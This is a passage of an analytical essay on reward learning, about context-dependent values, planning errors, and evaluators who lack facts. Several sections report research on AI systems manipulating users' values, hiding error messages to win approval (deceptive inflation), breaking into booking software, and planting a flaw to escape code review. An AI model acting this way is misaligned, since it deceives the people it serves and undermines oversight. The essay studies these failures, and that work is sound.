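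These examples are encouraging, but people today judge them by values that the same history produced. Someone who shared the authors' views about women might have called votes for women a failed extrapolation. Armstrong acknowledges this difficulty and thinks there is no true essence of human value to find, so no theory guarantees that extrapolation will succeed or that it must fail. Judging an extrapolation depends on values, and those values need extrapolating too. He adds that if people threw away the idea of legal equality and started again from the same feelings about fairness, they might not end up close to it.

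When several extrapolations remain, Armstrong suggests mixing them cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one option scores 10 on one candidate reward and 1 on the other, while a second option scores 5 on both. The first option ranks higher if the scores are simply added (11 to 10), but the second ranks higher if their natural logarithms are added (3.2 to 2.3), because a very low score on either reward greatly reduces the total. This works when people want some of each good, as most people want a world with both art and living humans.

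It is much less useful if the candidates are direct opposites, since every gain on one is a loss on the other. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined wanting a high bank balance up to some arbitrary point and a low one after that. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore possible reversals like this unless the person's behaviour shows some sign of them.

In the voting example, one compromise between "every copy votes" and "no copy votes" is for a person and all their copies to share a single vote. This would give each copy some say without giving anyone control. A formula for mixing rewards can select this option only if someone has already thought of it. Armstrong considers the difficulty of safe extrapolation far more an experimental question than a theoretical one. At the time of the interview, his experiments were on classifying images.

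### Inferring values from other values

Shah and presumably most of his listeners think it would be bad for one person to gain power by making copies of themselves, even though none of them has ever faced the choice. Something in their present values must already count against it. De Font-Reaulx (2025) offers a possible explanation in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, arguing that people value many things for their effects on other things they value. A learner that knew these connections could predict values that a person has never shown. For example, de Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows that he values his health can tell that he wouldn't want one there.

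He proposes a formula for the value of an outcome *o*:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the value the person places on *o* for its own sake. Each impact is how much *o* changes the expected value of some other outcome, given the person's beliefs. One of his examples is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that having flu is worth −100 to her, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The impact is 0.15 × 100 = 15. If the injection itself is worth −3, being vaccinated is worth 12 to her. If she learned she was already immune, being vaccinated would be worth −3 and she would stay at home, although what she values for its own sake would not have changed.

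De Font-Reaulx thinks standard IRL misses these connections. A learner that watched Miriam get vaccinated might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself, and it would then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu.

A learner that scored equal votes as good in themselves could make the same mistake. Suppose instead that people value equal votes at 1 for their own sake, and otherwise because they help to stop any one person taking control, an outcome worth −50. Among ordinary voters, equal votes might cut the chance of that outcome from 30% to 5%. This reduction is worth 12.5, so equal votes are worth 13.5 in total. If people could easily copy themselves, the same rule might raise the chance from 30% to 95%. This increase is worth −32.5, so the rule's total value would be −31.5. A learner that modelled why people want equal votes could predict that they would reject votes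 for copies, even with no data on copies and no change in people's underlying values.

This seems to me the best reply to Shah's example, but it depends on knowing r(o). Some people may think that a copy of a person is a person too, and deserves a vote whatever the consequences. Their other values may not determine how much weight they give this view, and they have made no past choices about copies from which a system could learn it. De Font-Reaulx argues that a system could easily infer people's attitudes even to unprecedented catastrophes. He is probably right, because a catastrophe damages nearly everything people care about. Inference is harder for something like the artificial womb, which might serve some of a person's values and conflict with others.

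Ammann had already objected to explaining changes in people's values by deeper values that stay fixed. In her example, Garry comes to love poetry, and someone explains that he always valued pleasure and has learned that poetry provides it. The same explanation would fit anything Garry came to like, so it doesn't help predict whether he will take to jazz.

The objection is weaker for more specific values. If we know that someone values their health, we can predict a good deal about their attitudes to vaccines and scorpions. De Font-Reaulx also cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain computes expected values. That evidence supports the idea that people value things for their effects, but not that the underlying values are few or stable. His paper is a proposal without experiments, so it does not show how many human values are like health and how many are like Garry's love of poetry.

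### Norms for roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a person's preferences probably can't guide a system in every context, so it recommends a different target. Annotators usually judge something by the standards for its kind, such as how well an answer follows instructions. A reward fitted to these judgements can work reasonably well within the task but is unlikely to generalise beyond it. Making the reward depend on context helps, but the paper describes this as solving several narrow problems and combining the solutions.

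The paper also considers predicting what people would want if they were better informed. This handles changes of mind that come from learning. But values also drift, people deliberately take up new ways of life, and some adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In these cases, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so more information does not show which a system should follow.

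The alternative is to align each system with the standards for its role. For a general-purpose assistant, these are the standards of an ideal assistant, who would not assume that a preference from one context carries over to another. If a person had to choose between options that seemed incomparable, the assistant would help them understand the options and leave the decision to them. It would let their values change without manipulating them, and might refuse to harm others on their behalf. The paper argues that RLHF already works partly like this, since annotators often judge answers by standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than by what they would want as users.

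In the Future of Life Institute interview, Shah similarly imagined a system that learns and follows human norms, from not murdering people to not smashing a glass in a restaurant for fun. It might still develop new technologies, but it would leave people to decide whether to deploy them.

But norms also developed in particular circumstances. One person, one vote is a norm, and so is the tolerance of friendly argument that makes Armstrong's ten-minute conversation seem harmless. People worked out what makes a good assistant by dealing with human assistants, none of whom could talk almost anyone into almost anything. The proposal's main advantage is that it covers cases where the system does not know what people want, because a good assistant would hold back and consult them. That gives people time to work out their views, but it slows decisions.

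*Beyond Preferences* accepts that imitating human judgements may not be enough for questions far from past experience. It suggests drawing on formal systems for reasoning about arguments and duties, which would let people check long chains of moral reasoning. These systems exist, but according to the paper, combining them with machine learning will take considerable work.

### Whether trained values carry over

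Training an assistant to follow a standard helps in a new context only if the model still follows the standard there. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured a related kind of generalization, from one value to others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models and trained four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time. One version of the training used 4,000 preference pairs per value, and another used synthetic examples of the value in action. They then gave the models about 11,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two values, and recorded how far each model had moved towards or away from each of the 66.

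Training on a value consistently strengthened it but also affected other values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activity when applying each value worked better, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible score for this type of measure was about 0.89. So a developer who reads a list of values before training can predict little about what else the training will change.

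Liu and colleagues also trained 64 versions of one model, each on a different set of six values. To test how firmly each version held its values, they inserted a response that went against those values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Versions whose six values were more alike internally tended to return to them more often, with a correlation of 0.43.

Other recent findings that Liu and colleagues cite are mixed. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training on insecure code made models behave badly in unrelated situations. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and substantially less accurate. But Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) found that training on specific good traits can improve behaviour across a variety of tests. Most relevant to context, Kearney and colleagues (2026)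 report that the values expressed by Anthropic's model Claude vary significantly with the language of the prompt.

These studies examine what models learn from training, not whether a learned reward matches anyone's values, and they don't test circumstances as unfamiliar as an election with copied voters. But if a change of language can alter the values a model expresses, developers have little reason to assume that a standard trained in today's contexts will hold when circumstances change much more.

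### Systems that change the people they serve

An AI system can also create new contexts. A system whose reward depends on a person's values can increase that reward by changing what the person wants, much as the shopping assistant could time its questions for when customers were hungry.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting a person's reward function change from step to step, partly in response to the system. In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and, once converted, each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, a system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them breaks even after two steps and gains 800 over ten by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained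 by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, since they add up clicks over time and each click reflects the user's state at that moment.

Shortening the period over which the system adds up scores would protect Bob, because converting him raises the score only at the third step. But clickbait gets its clicks in a single step, and the user loses trust only later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods.

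Another option is to judge every step by Bob's initial values. This protects him only if developers learn those values before he changes. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will convert him back if he recovers. Retraining may not help, because Bob may ask for more of the same. This is a further problem for continual updating, since each update records what a person wants now, including anything the system has led them to want.

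Acting on initial values can also lead a person into a life they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would by then score every step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each:

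| How the objective judges what happens | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Each step by the person's values at that step | Rewards converting Bob |
| Every step by the person's final values | Rewards converting Bob even if there is only one step |
| Every step by the person's initial values | Can lock those values in |
| By the values the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them to improve on those values, and can still reward influence |
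| Each step by current values, with any influence on values forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Only the immediate step | Can still reward clickbait |
| Every step by one privileged set of values | Somebody has to choose the set |
| By whether every version of the person prefers the result to inaction | May allow only inaction |

The researchers constructed these examples and chose the numbers, so the comparison shows the best strategy under each objective, not how often real systems learn to change people. They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems desirable. For instance, Bob might dread his first run and love every run after it. Many people would then want the system to encourage him, so the scores alone cannot determine whether a change is acceptable.

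Whether a change in values is legitimate may depend on how it comes about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann defends the same distinction in her essays by comparing people who come to love jazz. One man suspects that he is missing something and keeps going to concerts until he enjoys them. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make her love it. Someone else becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows them a stream of videos about it.

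Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how much the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. The concert-goer could have given up at any point, which the cult member largely could not do, and the recommender case falls in between. She offers this as a starting point that needs more testing, for instance against cases from parenting and education.

By this standard, a ten-minute conversation that rewrote someone's goals would be illegitimate, however pleasant, because the person would have no real chance to change course. But a reward learner cannot apply the standard to ordinary preference data. The concert-goer and the cult member might choose exactly the same records, and their choices would not show how either came to like jazz. The history of a preference is therefore another kind of hidden context. Asking people may not help much, since the cult member might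 well say she had discovered jazz for herself.

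## Planning errors and missing knowledge as the larger problem

Learned rewards can also be wrong for reasons that have little to do with context. People procrastinate, misjudge risks and approve of work they haven't understood, and a learner that assumes this behavior reflects what they value will build the mistakes into the reward. The fourth premise of the argument from context is that the errors caused by context-dependence are not small compared with these. On the rival view they are small, and developers should worry first about people's poor planning and missing knowledge.

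*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), a talk on how AI systems could come to pursue the wrong goals, comes closest to stating the rival view. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, lists several ways to end up with a bad reward. The first is that people give wrong feedback about what they want, because they are irrational or see only part of what happened. She puts this ahead of disagreement between people and changes in what they want: "before any of that, our feedback sucks." But the order of points in a talk doesn't measure their importance, and she doesn't call context-dependence a side problem. The full rival view combines her ordering with several papers on planning errors and missing knowledge, none of which claims that context matters less.

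Planning errors and missing knowledge are arguably the larger problem because every choice depends on the chooser's planning and beliefs. Faults in these can therefore distort all of a learner's data, even data from a single, perfectly recorded context, whereas hidden context distorts data only where it varies and affects some options more than others. Many apparent effects of context may also be errors. The office workers who ordered next week's snack while hungry probably misjudged what they would want when it came, and some of the people who answered the disease problem would presumably reject their answer if they saw the other wording.

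### A missed deadline

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Rohin Shah described a graduate student who procrastinates, works frantically as a deadline approaches and misses it anyway. A learner that assumed the student plans perfectly might infer that graduate students like missing deadlines, and an assistant that acted on that inference would help the student miss the next one.

Shah and colleagues give a slightly different version, in which the student starts a month early, expects the paper to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that allows only for random mistakes cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. Assuming the wrong systematic mistake can also mislead the learner. If it attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting, it might infer that the student enjoys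 long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

The procrastinator may know how long the paper will take and still not start, which is a planning error. The student who wrongly expects to need two weeks is missing knowledge. A reminder might help the first, and a better estimate would help the second. Both want to submit the paper throughout, so the example supports the rival view that behaviour can change a great deal between the first week and the last night without their values having to change.

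### Behaviour fits any reward

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behaviour is not enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. In their notation, a planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, which is a complete rule for what the person does in every situation. Even a learner that knows π perfectly cannot tell which planner and reward function produced it, because for every reward function R, there is some planner with p(R) = π.

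To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the policy is compatible with every reward. Shah gives the example of always choosing an apple over an orange. He may like apples and be good at getting what he likes, or he may like oranges and have a bias that always makes him choose the opposite of what he wants.

A planner that ignores its reward is a strange theory of a person, and scientists often deal with strange theories by preferring simpler ones. That doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so any program for the pair is almost a program for the policy as well. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But three useless pairs are hardly more complex than the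 policy:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

In the student's case, the first pair describes someone who wants nothing and acts out of habit. The second describes someone who loves everything they do, including missing the deadline, and the third describes someone who always chooses what they hate.

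Suppose that in the correct pair, the student wants to submit the paper and plans badly. The same behaviour results from another pair, in which the student wants not to submit it and the planner flips the sign of the reward, then plans just as badly. The flip adds almost nothing to the program, so a preference for simplicity gives the learner no good reason to choose the student's real reward over its exact opposite.

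Whatever an AI system does, a person's behaviour is consistent with some reward function under which the system's loss is at least half the maximum possible. Observing the person in more situations may not help.

One step of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the useless ones. They give reasons to expect this but do not prove it. For example, a realistic planner has to include details such as the exact size of each bias and why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture.

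People infer each other's wants every day, so the theorem does not make the task hopeless. Shah suggests that people do this by using themselves as a rough model of how others think, and that they do worse when the model fits badly. He has noticed, for instance, that Americans often struggle to understand how Indians see family expectations. A learner could make similar assumptions about how people think. It could assume that people usually choose what they want when the consequences are obvious, which would rule out the explanation that a man who always takes apples prefers oranges. It could also assume that people are less likely to find the best action as a task gets harder.

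Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they say what counts as acting reasonably and no observation can establish them. They also cite evidence that such judgements vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and within one person. Even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. So the assumptions a learner needs in order to correct planning errors may themselves depend on context.

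The theorem also shows a danger in the usual remedy for context-dependence, because adding more facts about the situation to the reward function can always explain away a mistake. The second useless pair takes this to the extreme, with a reward function that scores every action separately in every situation. A learner that had the date as an input could explain the procrastinating student by scoring work low for three weeks and high on the last night. Shah gave a similar warning on AXRP. If someone eats cake and also wears a seat belt, a learner that assumed perfect planning might infer that the person objects to dying in a violent accident but not to dying from the effects of eating cake.

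### Learning the planner

Some researchers design the learner to account for particular human mistakes. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman took this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). According to Armstrong and Mindermann, their method identifies biases such as short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting while inferring the person's preferences. But the developer has to know which biases to include.

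Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the biases instead. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One person planned perfectly. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one of whom gave in to small rewards along the way while the other took long, risky detours to avoid temptation. Of the other three, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version that made random mistakes, for a total of 12.

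The learner received 8,000 demonstrations and assumed that each person planned the same way across all the grids. In one version, it was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the grids, used them to learn the planner, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In another, it was given no rewards, so it first trained its planner to imitate perfect planning, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. To score each version, the researchers planned perfectly with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the best possible true reward this earned. The last two columns of the table average their results for the biased people, five without noise and five with it.

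| Method | All 12 | Biased, no noise | Biased and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 86.4% | 55.1% |
| Assume only random mistakes | 79.7% | 74.8% | 83.6% |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| Learn the planner, near-perfect start | 86.4% | 86.6% | 84.7% |
| Learn the planner, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, no allowance for bias | 71.9% | 95.3% | 56.0% |

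The learner with neither known rewards nor a near-perfect start earned about as much as it would have with random rewards, as the theorem would suggest. Yet it predicted behaviour better than the version with a near-perfect start. When the person planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of their moves correctly in new grids, compared with 64% for the other version. A developer choosing between the two by their predictions would therefore have picked the one whose rewards worked about as well as random ones.

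On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming either perfect planning or random mistakes, but most of the gain seems to come from handling random mistakes. Assuming perfect planning did as well as learning people's biases when the biased people made no random mistakes. When they did make them, assuming random mistakes did almost as well as learning a planner that started out near-perfect. Learning the planner had a clear advantage only when it had known rewards to learn from, and developers will rarely have those for real people.

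The neural network also introduced errors. An exact planner that made no allowance for bias earned 98.1% of the possible reward for the person who planned perfectly, and an average of 95.3% for the five with biases and no noise. So in that comparison the biases reduced the reward by about 3 percentage points on average, and by nearly 11 in the worst case, short-sightedness.

That is weak support for the view that planning errors are the larger problem. But the grids made rewards easy to infer despite planning errors. Shah explained on AXRP that finding the square with the highest reward mattered most, and a biased person who eventually gets there shows the learner where it is. A student who misses a deadline gives the learner no similar evidence of what they wanted.

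### How accurate the model of people must be

A developer will never have a perfect model of how people choose, so a lot depends on how much damage small errors in the model do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one alarming result and one reassuring result about this.

The alarming result concerns people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering wheel angles. For any set of observations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the model only at the exact actions in the data. If the driver turned the wheel by 3.217 degrees, for instance, the change affects that angle but not 3.2 or 3.3. This hardly alters the person's overall behaviour,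 but it completely changes what the data imply about the reward. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

The reassuring result requires the probability of each choice to respond to the reward in a regular way. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead them to prefer vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition,

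expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how much worse the learner's model predicts the person's choices than the correct model would, and c is larger when the choices identify one reward more clearly. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.08. Halving the divergence halves that limit, so work on better models of people should bring steady improvement.

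The limit can be very loose, however. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by short-sightedness, using the discount factor, which is the weight a person gives the next step's reward compared with this one's. Suppose there are five possible actions and no reward exceeds 1. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.5 and the true one is 0.4, the divergence is at most about 3.3. If the learner assumes 0.99 and the true one is 0.9, the two factors are slightly closer, but the limit is 900, which is too large to be useful. The guarantee is therefore weakest for long-term plans, such as writing a paper over a month.

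Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the learner's model of the players from near-perfect play towards how they actually played, the error in the inferred reward shrank, and there was no sign that a small inaccuracy in the model caused a large error. But the only unknown in the reward was the position of the pad. The researchers also assumed that the right model and enough data would determine the reward, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

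Some mistakes even help a learner that knows about them. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Dragan give the example of someone near a hole who could try for either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of the paper, a learner that knows the type of irrationality can infer the reward better from an irrational person than from one who plans perfectly.

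Mistakes also change as people learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the reward of someone who chooses badly at first and improves with experience. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible for others. Hong and colleagues also simulated players who were still learning Lunar Lander, and again found that the error in the inferred reward was small when the reward learner's model of the players was close to their behaviour.

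### People who lack the facts

Suppose a woman walks across town to a library that closed last week. A learner that assumed she knew about the closure might infer that she enjoys the walk, when she wanted a book. In principle, the learner could avoid this error by modelling her beliefs as well as her wants. Hong and colleagues cite work by Siddharth Reddy and others which found that the inferred reward is more accurate when the learner also learns what people wrongly believe about how a system behaves.

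The problem is harder when people judge an AI system's work and the system affects what they see. In Dragan's example, a user asks for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The system breaks into the booking software and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation, knows nothing about the break-in, and gives a thumbs-up.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from feedback like this. They assume that the evaluator considers everything that could have happened, given what was observed, and judges by the average value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one seems. Ordinary RLHF ignores the difference between what happened and what the evaluator saw, so it learns how good the result looks.

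In the paper's main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install a program that needs them. If the second step fails, the assistant can either show the error message or send it somewhere the user won't see it. Suppose the true reward is −5 for a visible failure and −6 for a hidden one, because the user can't fix a hidden failure straight away. A user who sees no error will usually assume that the assistant stopped after installing the drivers, which has a reward of 0. If they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, they rate the result at −0.6. The learned reward is therefore 4.4 higher for hiding a failure than for showing it, even though the true reward is 1 lower. The assistant loses this incentive only if the user thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely.

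A very suspicious user causes a different problem. Suppose the second step would probably fail, so the assistant ought to stop after the drivers. A user who thinks a silent result means a hidden failure 90% of the time rates it at −5.4, which is worse than a visible failure, so the assistant scores higher by attempting the installation and failing openly. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the assistant accepts a worse outcome to make a good impression, and they call the first problem deceptive inflation. They prove that if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, then any policy RLHF favours that is worse than the best one must show at least one of these faults compared with the best.

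A learner with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes recover the true reward. When it can, small errors in that model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In other cases, even unlimited comparisons are not enough to identify the true reward. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages along the way, and the user, who cannot tell the difference, thinks there is a 20% chance that it did. The user's judgements determine only the average, which is 5. A learner could match this average by assigning 25 to successes with suppressed messages and 0 to the others (0.2 × 25 = 5). That reward would strongly favour suppressing error messages.

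Lang and colleagues describe their work as complementary to that of Siththaranjan and colleagues on hidden context. In the recipe example, the learner lacked the cook's information about who was eating. In the installation example, the person judging the system does not know that the installation failed, although the system has that information.

### Which problem is larger

The experiments don't show which problem is larger, because they use different measures. Shah and colleagues report percentages of the reward in a grid, Hong and colleagues report errors in the position of a landing pad, and Siththaranjan and colleagues report how often reward models scored harmful answers higher. A fair comparison would vary planning errors, false beliefs and hidden context in one setup, and measure how much value the same people lose to each. Without such an experiment, we can still compare how each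 problem changes when systems get more data, ask questions, or become more capable.

More data of the same kind would not solve any of the three problems. With hidden context, the learner still gets a ranking by win rate. The theorem applies even to a learner that knows the whole policy, and comparisons never reveal a difference that the evaluators can't see. Different data can help, though. With hidden context, the missing information is often a plain fact that developers can record, such as who is coming to dinner. No sensor can record that a choice was a mistake, because judging it to be one depends on a normative assumption. This supports the rival view, at least for context that people notice and are willing to share.

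Another common suggestion is to keep the learner uncertain about the reward. Dragan thinks this would help with accidental patterns in the data, for instance when people gave a thumbs-up to answers that happened to include emojis. She adds that the learner would still draw the wrong conclusions from systematically biased feedback.

Asking people what they wanted works well for many planning errors. The student can say that they wanted to submit the paper. Shah told AXRP that he had come to see learning systematic biases as less important for alignment, though he thought developers would have to account for them at some point. In his example, a system asked to design a city would read about city planning, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person in charge. It would get much less than a fifth of its information from watching people's behaviour. That weakens the case that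 planning errors are the larger problem, since most of the difficulty in the theorem comes from relying on behaviour alone. Questions are less reliable when people's answers depend on when they're asked, as with the chocolates, or when people don't recognise their own biases.

Asking users helps least when they lack knowledge. A user who has never seen the error message cannot report it, so the system has to tell them, and a system with a badly learned reward may have an incentive not to. Lang and colleagues suggest research on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, which they describe as an unsolved problem. Dragan considered asking a model what people would want. She found this promising, but in her 2024 example the model rejected a plan when asked for an explanation and approved it when asked only for a yes or no, so its answers depended on wording, as people's do.

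Greater ability affects the problems differently. A learner that assumes people plan perfectly infers a reward that their past behaviour already maximised. As Shah pointed out, a system that maximises this reward will mostly do what they would have done. An assistant that handles deadlines as badly as the student does is disappointing, but not especially dangerous. The risk is greater once the system can do things the student couldn't, such as filling the calendar so that the student is certain to miss the deadline.

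The problem of missing knowledge grows more directly with capability, because a more capable system can do more things that people can't check. Dragan mentions a study of a task with a known true reward, in which RLHF made the system look better to human evaluators while its actual performance got worse. She also imagines a coding system that learns to value getting its changes accepted. While people review every change, this mostly means writing code that looks good to them. If the system is later allowed to run experiments without review, its best strategy may be to plant a flaw that lets it make further changes without oversight.

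But context-dependence can also become a bigger problem as systems become more capable, because they can help create circumstances, such as elections with copied voters, that are further from anything people's past choices cover. Dragan says that the failures she describes depend on differences between training and use, such as longer time horizons, new situations and new information. Her talk is therefore stronger evidence that bad feedback is a problem than that context-dependence isn't one.

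Based on these comparisons, missing knowledge is the stronger candidate for the larger problem, especially where systems do work that their evaluators cannot follow. Planning errors are a weaker candidate because people can explain many of their mistakes and the simulated biases did little harm.

Developers also can't deal with planning errors first and leave context for later. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and acknowledged that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. The student who expects a paper to take two weeks but needs four may judge very well how long it takes to reach the airport. A learner that doubled both estimates would allow enough time for the paper, but would leave the student waiting at the airport for hours. To correct the estimates, the learner would have to know which task each estimate was for.

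## Whether a context effect is a value or a mistake

A clock can show that the student was wrong about the paper and right about the airport, but when someone wants different things in two contexts, there is no such simple test of whether one of the choices was a mistake. The argument from context assumes, as its fifth premise, that the variation is not a mistake a good learner should correct. If that premise is false, the rival view already covers context effects, but if it is true, a learner that corrects them takes away something people care about.

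### Meat at family feasts

Suppose Nadia never buys or cooks meat for herself, but eats her grandmother's roast lamb at family feasts. An AI assistant orders her groceries and answers her invitations, and it has records of her eating lentils on ordinary evenings and lamb at every feast. A cousin has just written to ask what she will eat at the next one.

Perhaps Nadia is giving in to temptation. She has decided to eat no meat anywhere, but she can't resist the smell of the lamb, and on the way home she regrets eating it. That would be a planning error, and a helpful assistant would offer to ask the cousin for a vegetarian dish.

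Or perhaps Nadia eats the lamb only because she thinks refusing would hurt her grandmother, who would in fact be happy to cook something else. If the assistant knows this, it should tell Nadia and let her decide.

She may also have all the facts and regret nothing. As a granddaughter at the family table, she gives more weight to sharing the dish, and less to the animal, than in her own kitchen. In that case, the assistant should keep ordering lentils for her home and tell the cousin that she will have the lamb.

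Even without regret or ignorance, her values might be the same in both places. How much she cares about animals and about pleasing her grandmother may never change, but her grandmother is only present at feasts. Suppose someone at the feast offered her cheap sausages to take home. If her values were the same in both places, she would refuse them, as she does in the shop, but if she cared less about animals during feasts, she might accept.

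A wrong guess by the assistant can do harm. If Nadia values eating meat at feasts but the assistant treats it as a weakness, it will arrange a separate plate for her every time, and she will lose the shared meal. The assistant will then see that she has stopped eating meat, which looks like success. If she regrets eating meat but the assistant treats it as something she values, it will keep helping her to do it. More records of what she eats would not help, because behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

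### Preferences without the errors

Welfare economists, who judge policies by how well off they make people, have the same problem. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe a common answer, which they call preference purification. The economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and judges policies by the corrected preferences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, say people would decide better with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

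One version closely resembles dividing a person into a reward function and a planner. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers contradict one another. The doctor fits a model to the answers that allows for distortions, such as giving losses extra weight, then removes the distortions and follows the preferences that remain. Infante and colleagues doubt that the distortions are errors of reasoning. In such a model, people may choose as if they had the probabilities wrong, but someone who has just heard that a chance is 1% does not believe it is anything else.

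Some mistakes are clear. When energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, people often fail to pick the cheapest, and nobody thinks they prefer to pay more. Other cases are harder. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just been given a coffee mug put a median value of $7.12 on it when asked to sell, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

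Purification assumes that someone who reasoned without error would have the same preferences in every context. Infante and colleagues think nobody has justified this assumption, and they challenge it with a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and all published information. Infante and colleagues ask whether the position of the cake would still affect his choice.

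They argue that which food is at the front could still affect SuperReasoner's choice. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. He still feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front, and acting on it breaks no rule of good reasoning. If rationality required him to rank the two anyway, he would have to make up a ranking, and we would learn nothing from it about what Joe wants.

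This argument assumes that the facts do not determine a ranking of cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues do not prove this. They say only that they know of no argument, in behavioural economics or the theory of rational choice, that some formula must always determine such a ranking. That seems enough to show that context-dependence alone does not prove a mistake.

But it does not show that the position of the cake matters to Joe. If the cafeteria never changed its display again, he would lose nothing he cares about. Nadia, however, might lose a good deal if her assistant made her eat the same way everywhere. So some context effects are neither mistakes nor values, and a learner could remove some of them with little loss to the person.

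### Replies to the thought experiment

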